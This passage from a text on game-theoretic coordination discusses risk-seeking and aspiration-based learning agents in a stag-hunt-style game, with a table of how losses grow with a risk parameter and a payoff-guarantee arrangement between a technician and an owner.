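Agents that are readier to try A may also keep playing it when their partners don't, so the designer can leave the most cooperative agents with the lowest payoffs. In the split state with an average payoff of 1.97, the risk-seekers earn 1.2 each, while the B players earn 2.3 because they benefit from the risk-seekers' logs.

The next table shows how this exposure grows with the risk parameter in a large workshop. The loss is B's average payoff minus A's, at the lowest share of A players for which the agent still chooses A.

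| Risk parameter θ | Share on A needed to keep playing it | Largest average loss per match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 49% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.94 |

A value just above the cutoff of 0.28 limits the losses but makes A only slightly harder to leave than B. A higher value makes A more secure against occasional mistakes but protects the agents less against partners who have stopped cooperating for good. The stag-hunting pairs in Gonzales and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness.

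Aspiration-based learners can be slow to leave a failed partnership for a different reason. Using the payoffs raised by 1, suppose an agent is used to earning 5 from A, and its partner switches permanently to B. The agent now earns 1 from A and could earn 3 from B, but both fall short of its aspiration of 5, so it learns almost nothing from either. At the step sizes in Chasparis's simulations, its aspiration takes about 190 rounds to fall to 3, and B doesn't begin to seem satisfactory until then.

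A payoff guarantee protects the technician by passing her loss to the owner. With a guarantee of 2.5, she has no reason to stop writing logs even if all her partners have permanently switched to B. The owner would then pay her 2.5 per match for logs that otherwise earn her nothing and raise each partner's payoff by only 1.
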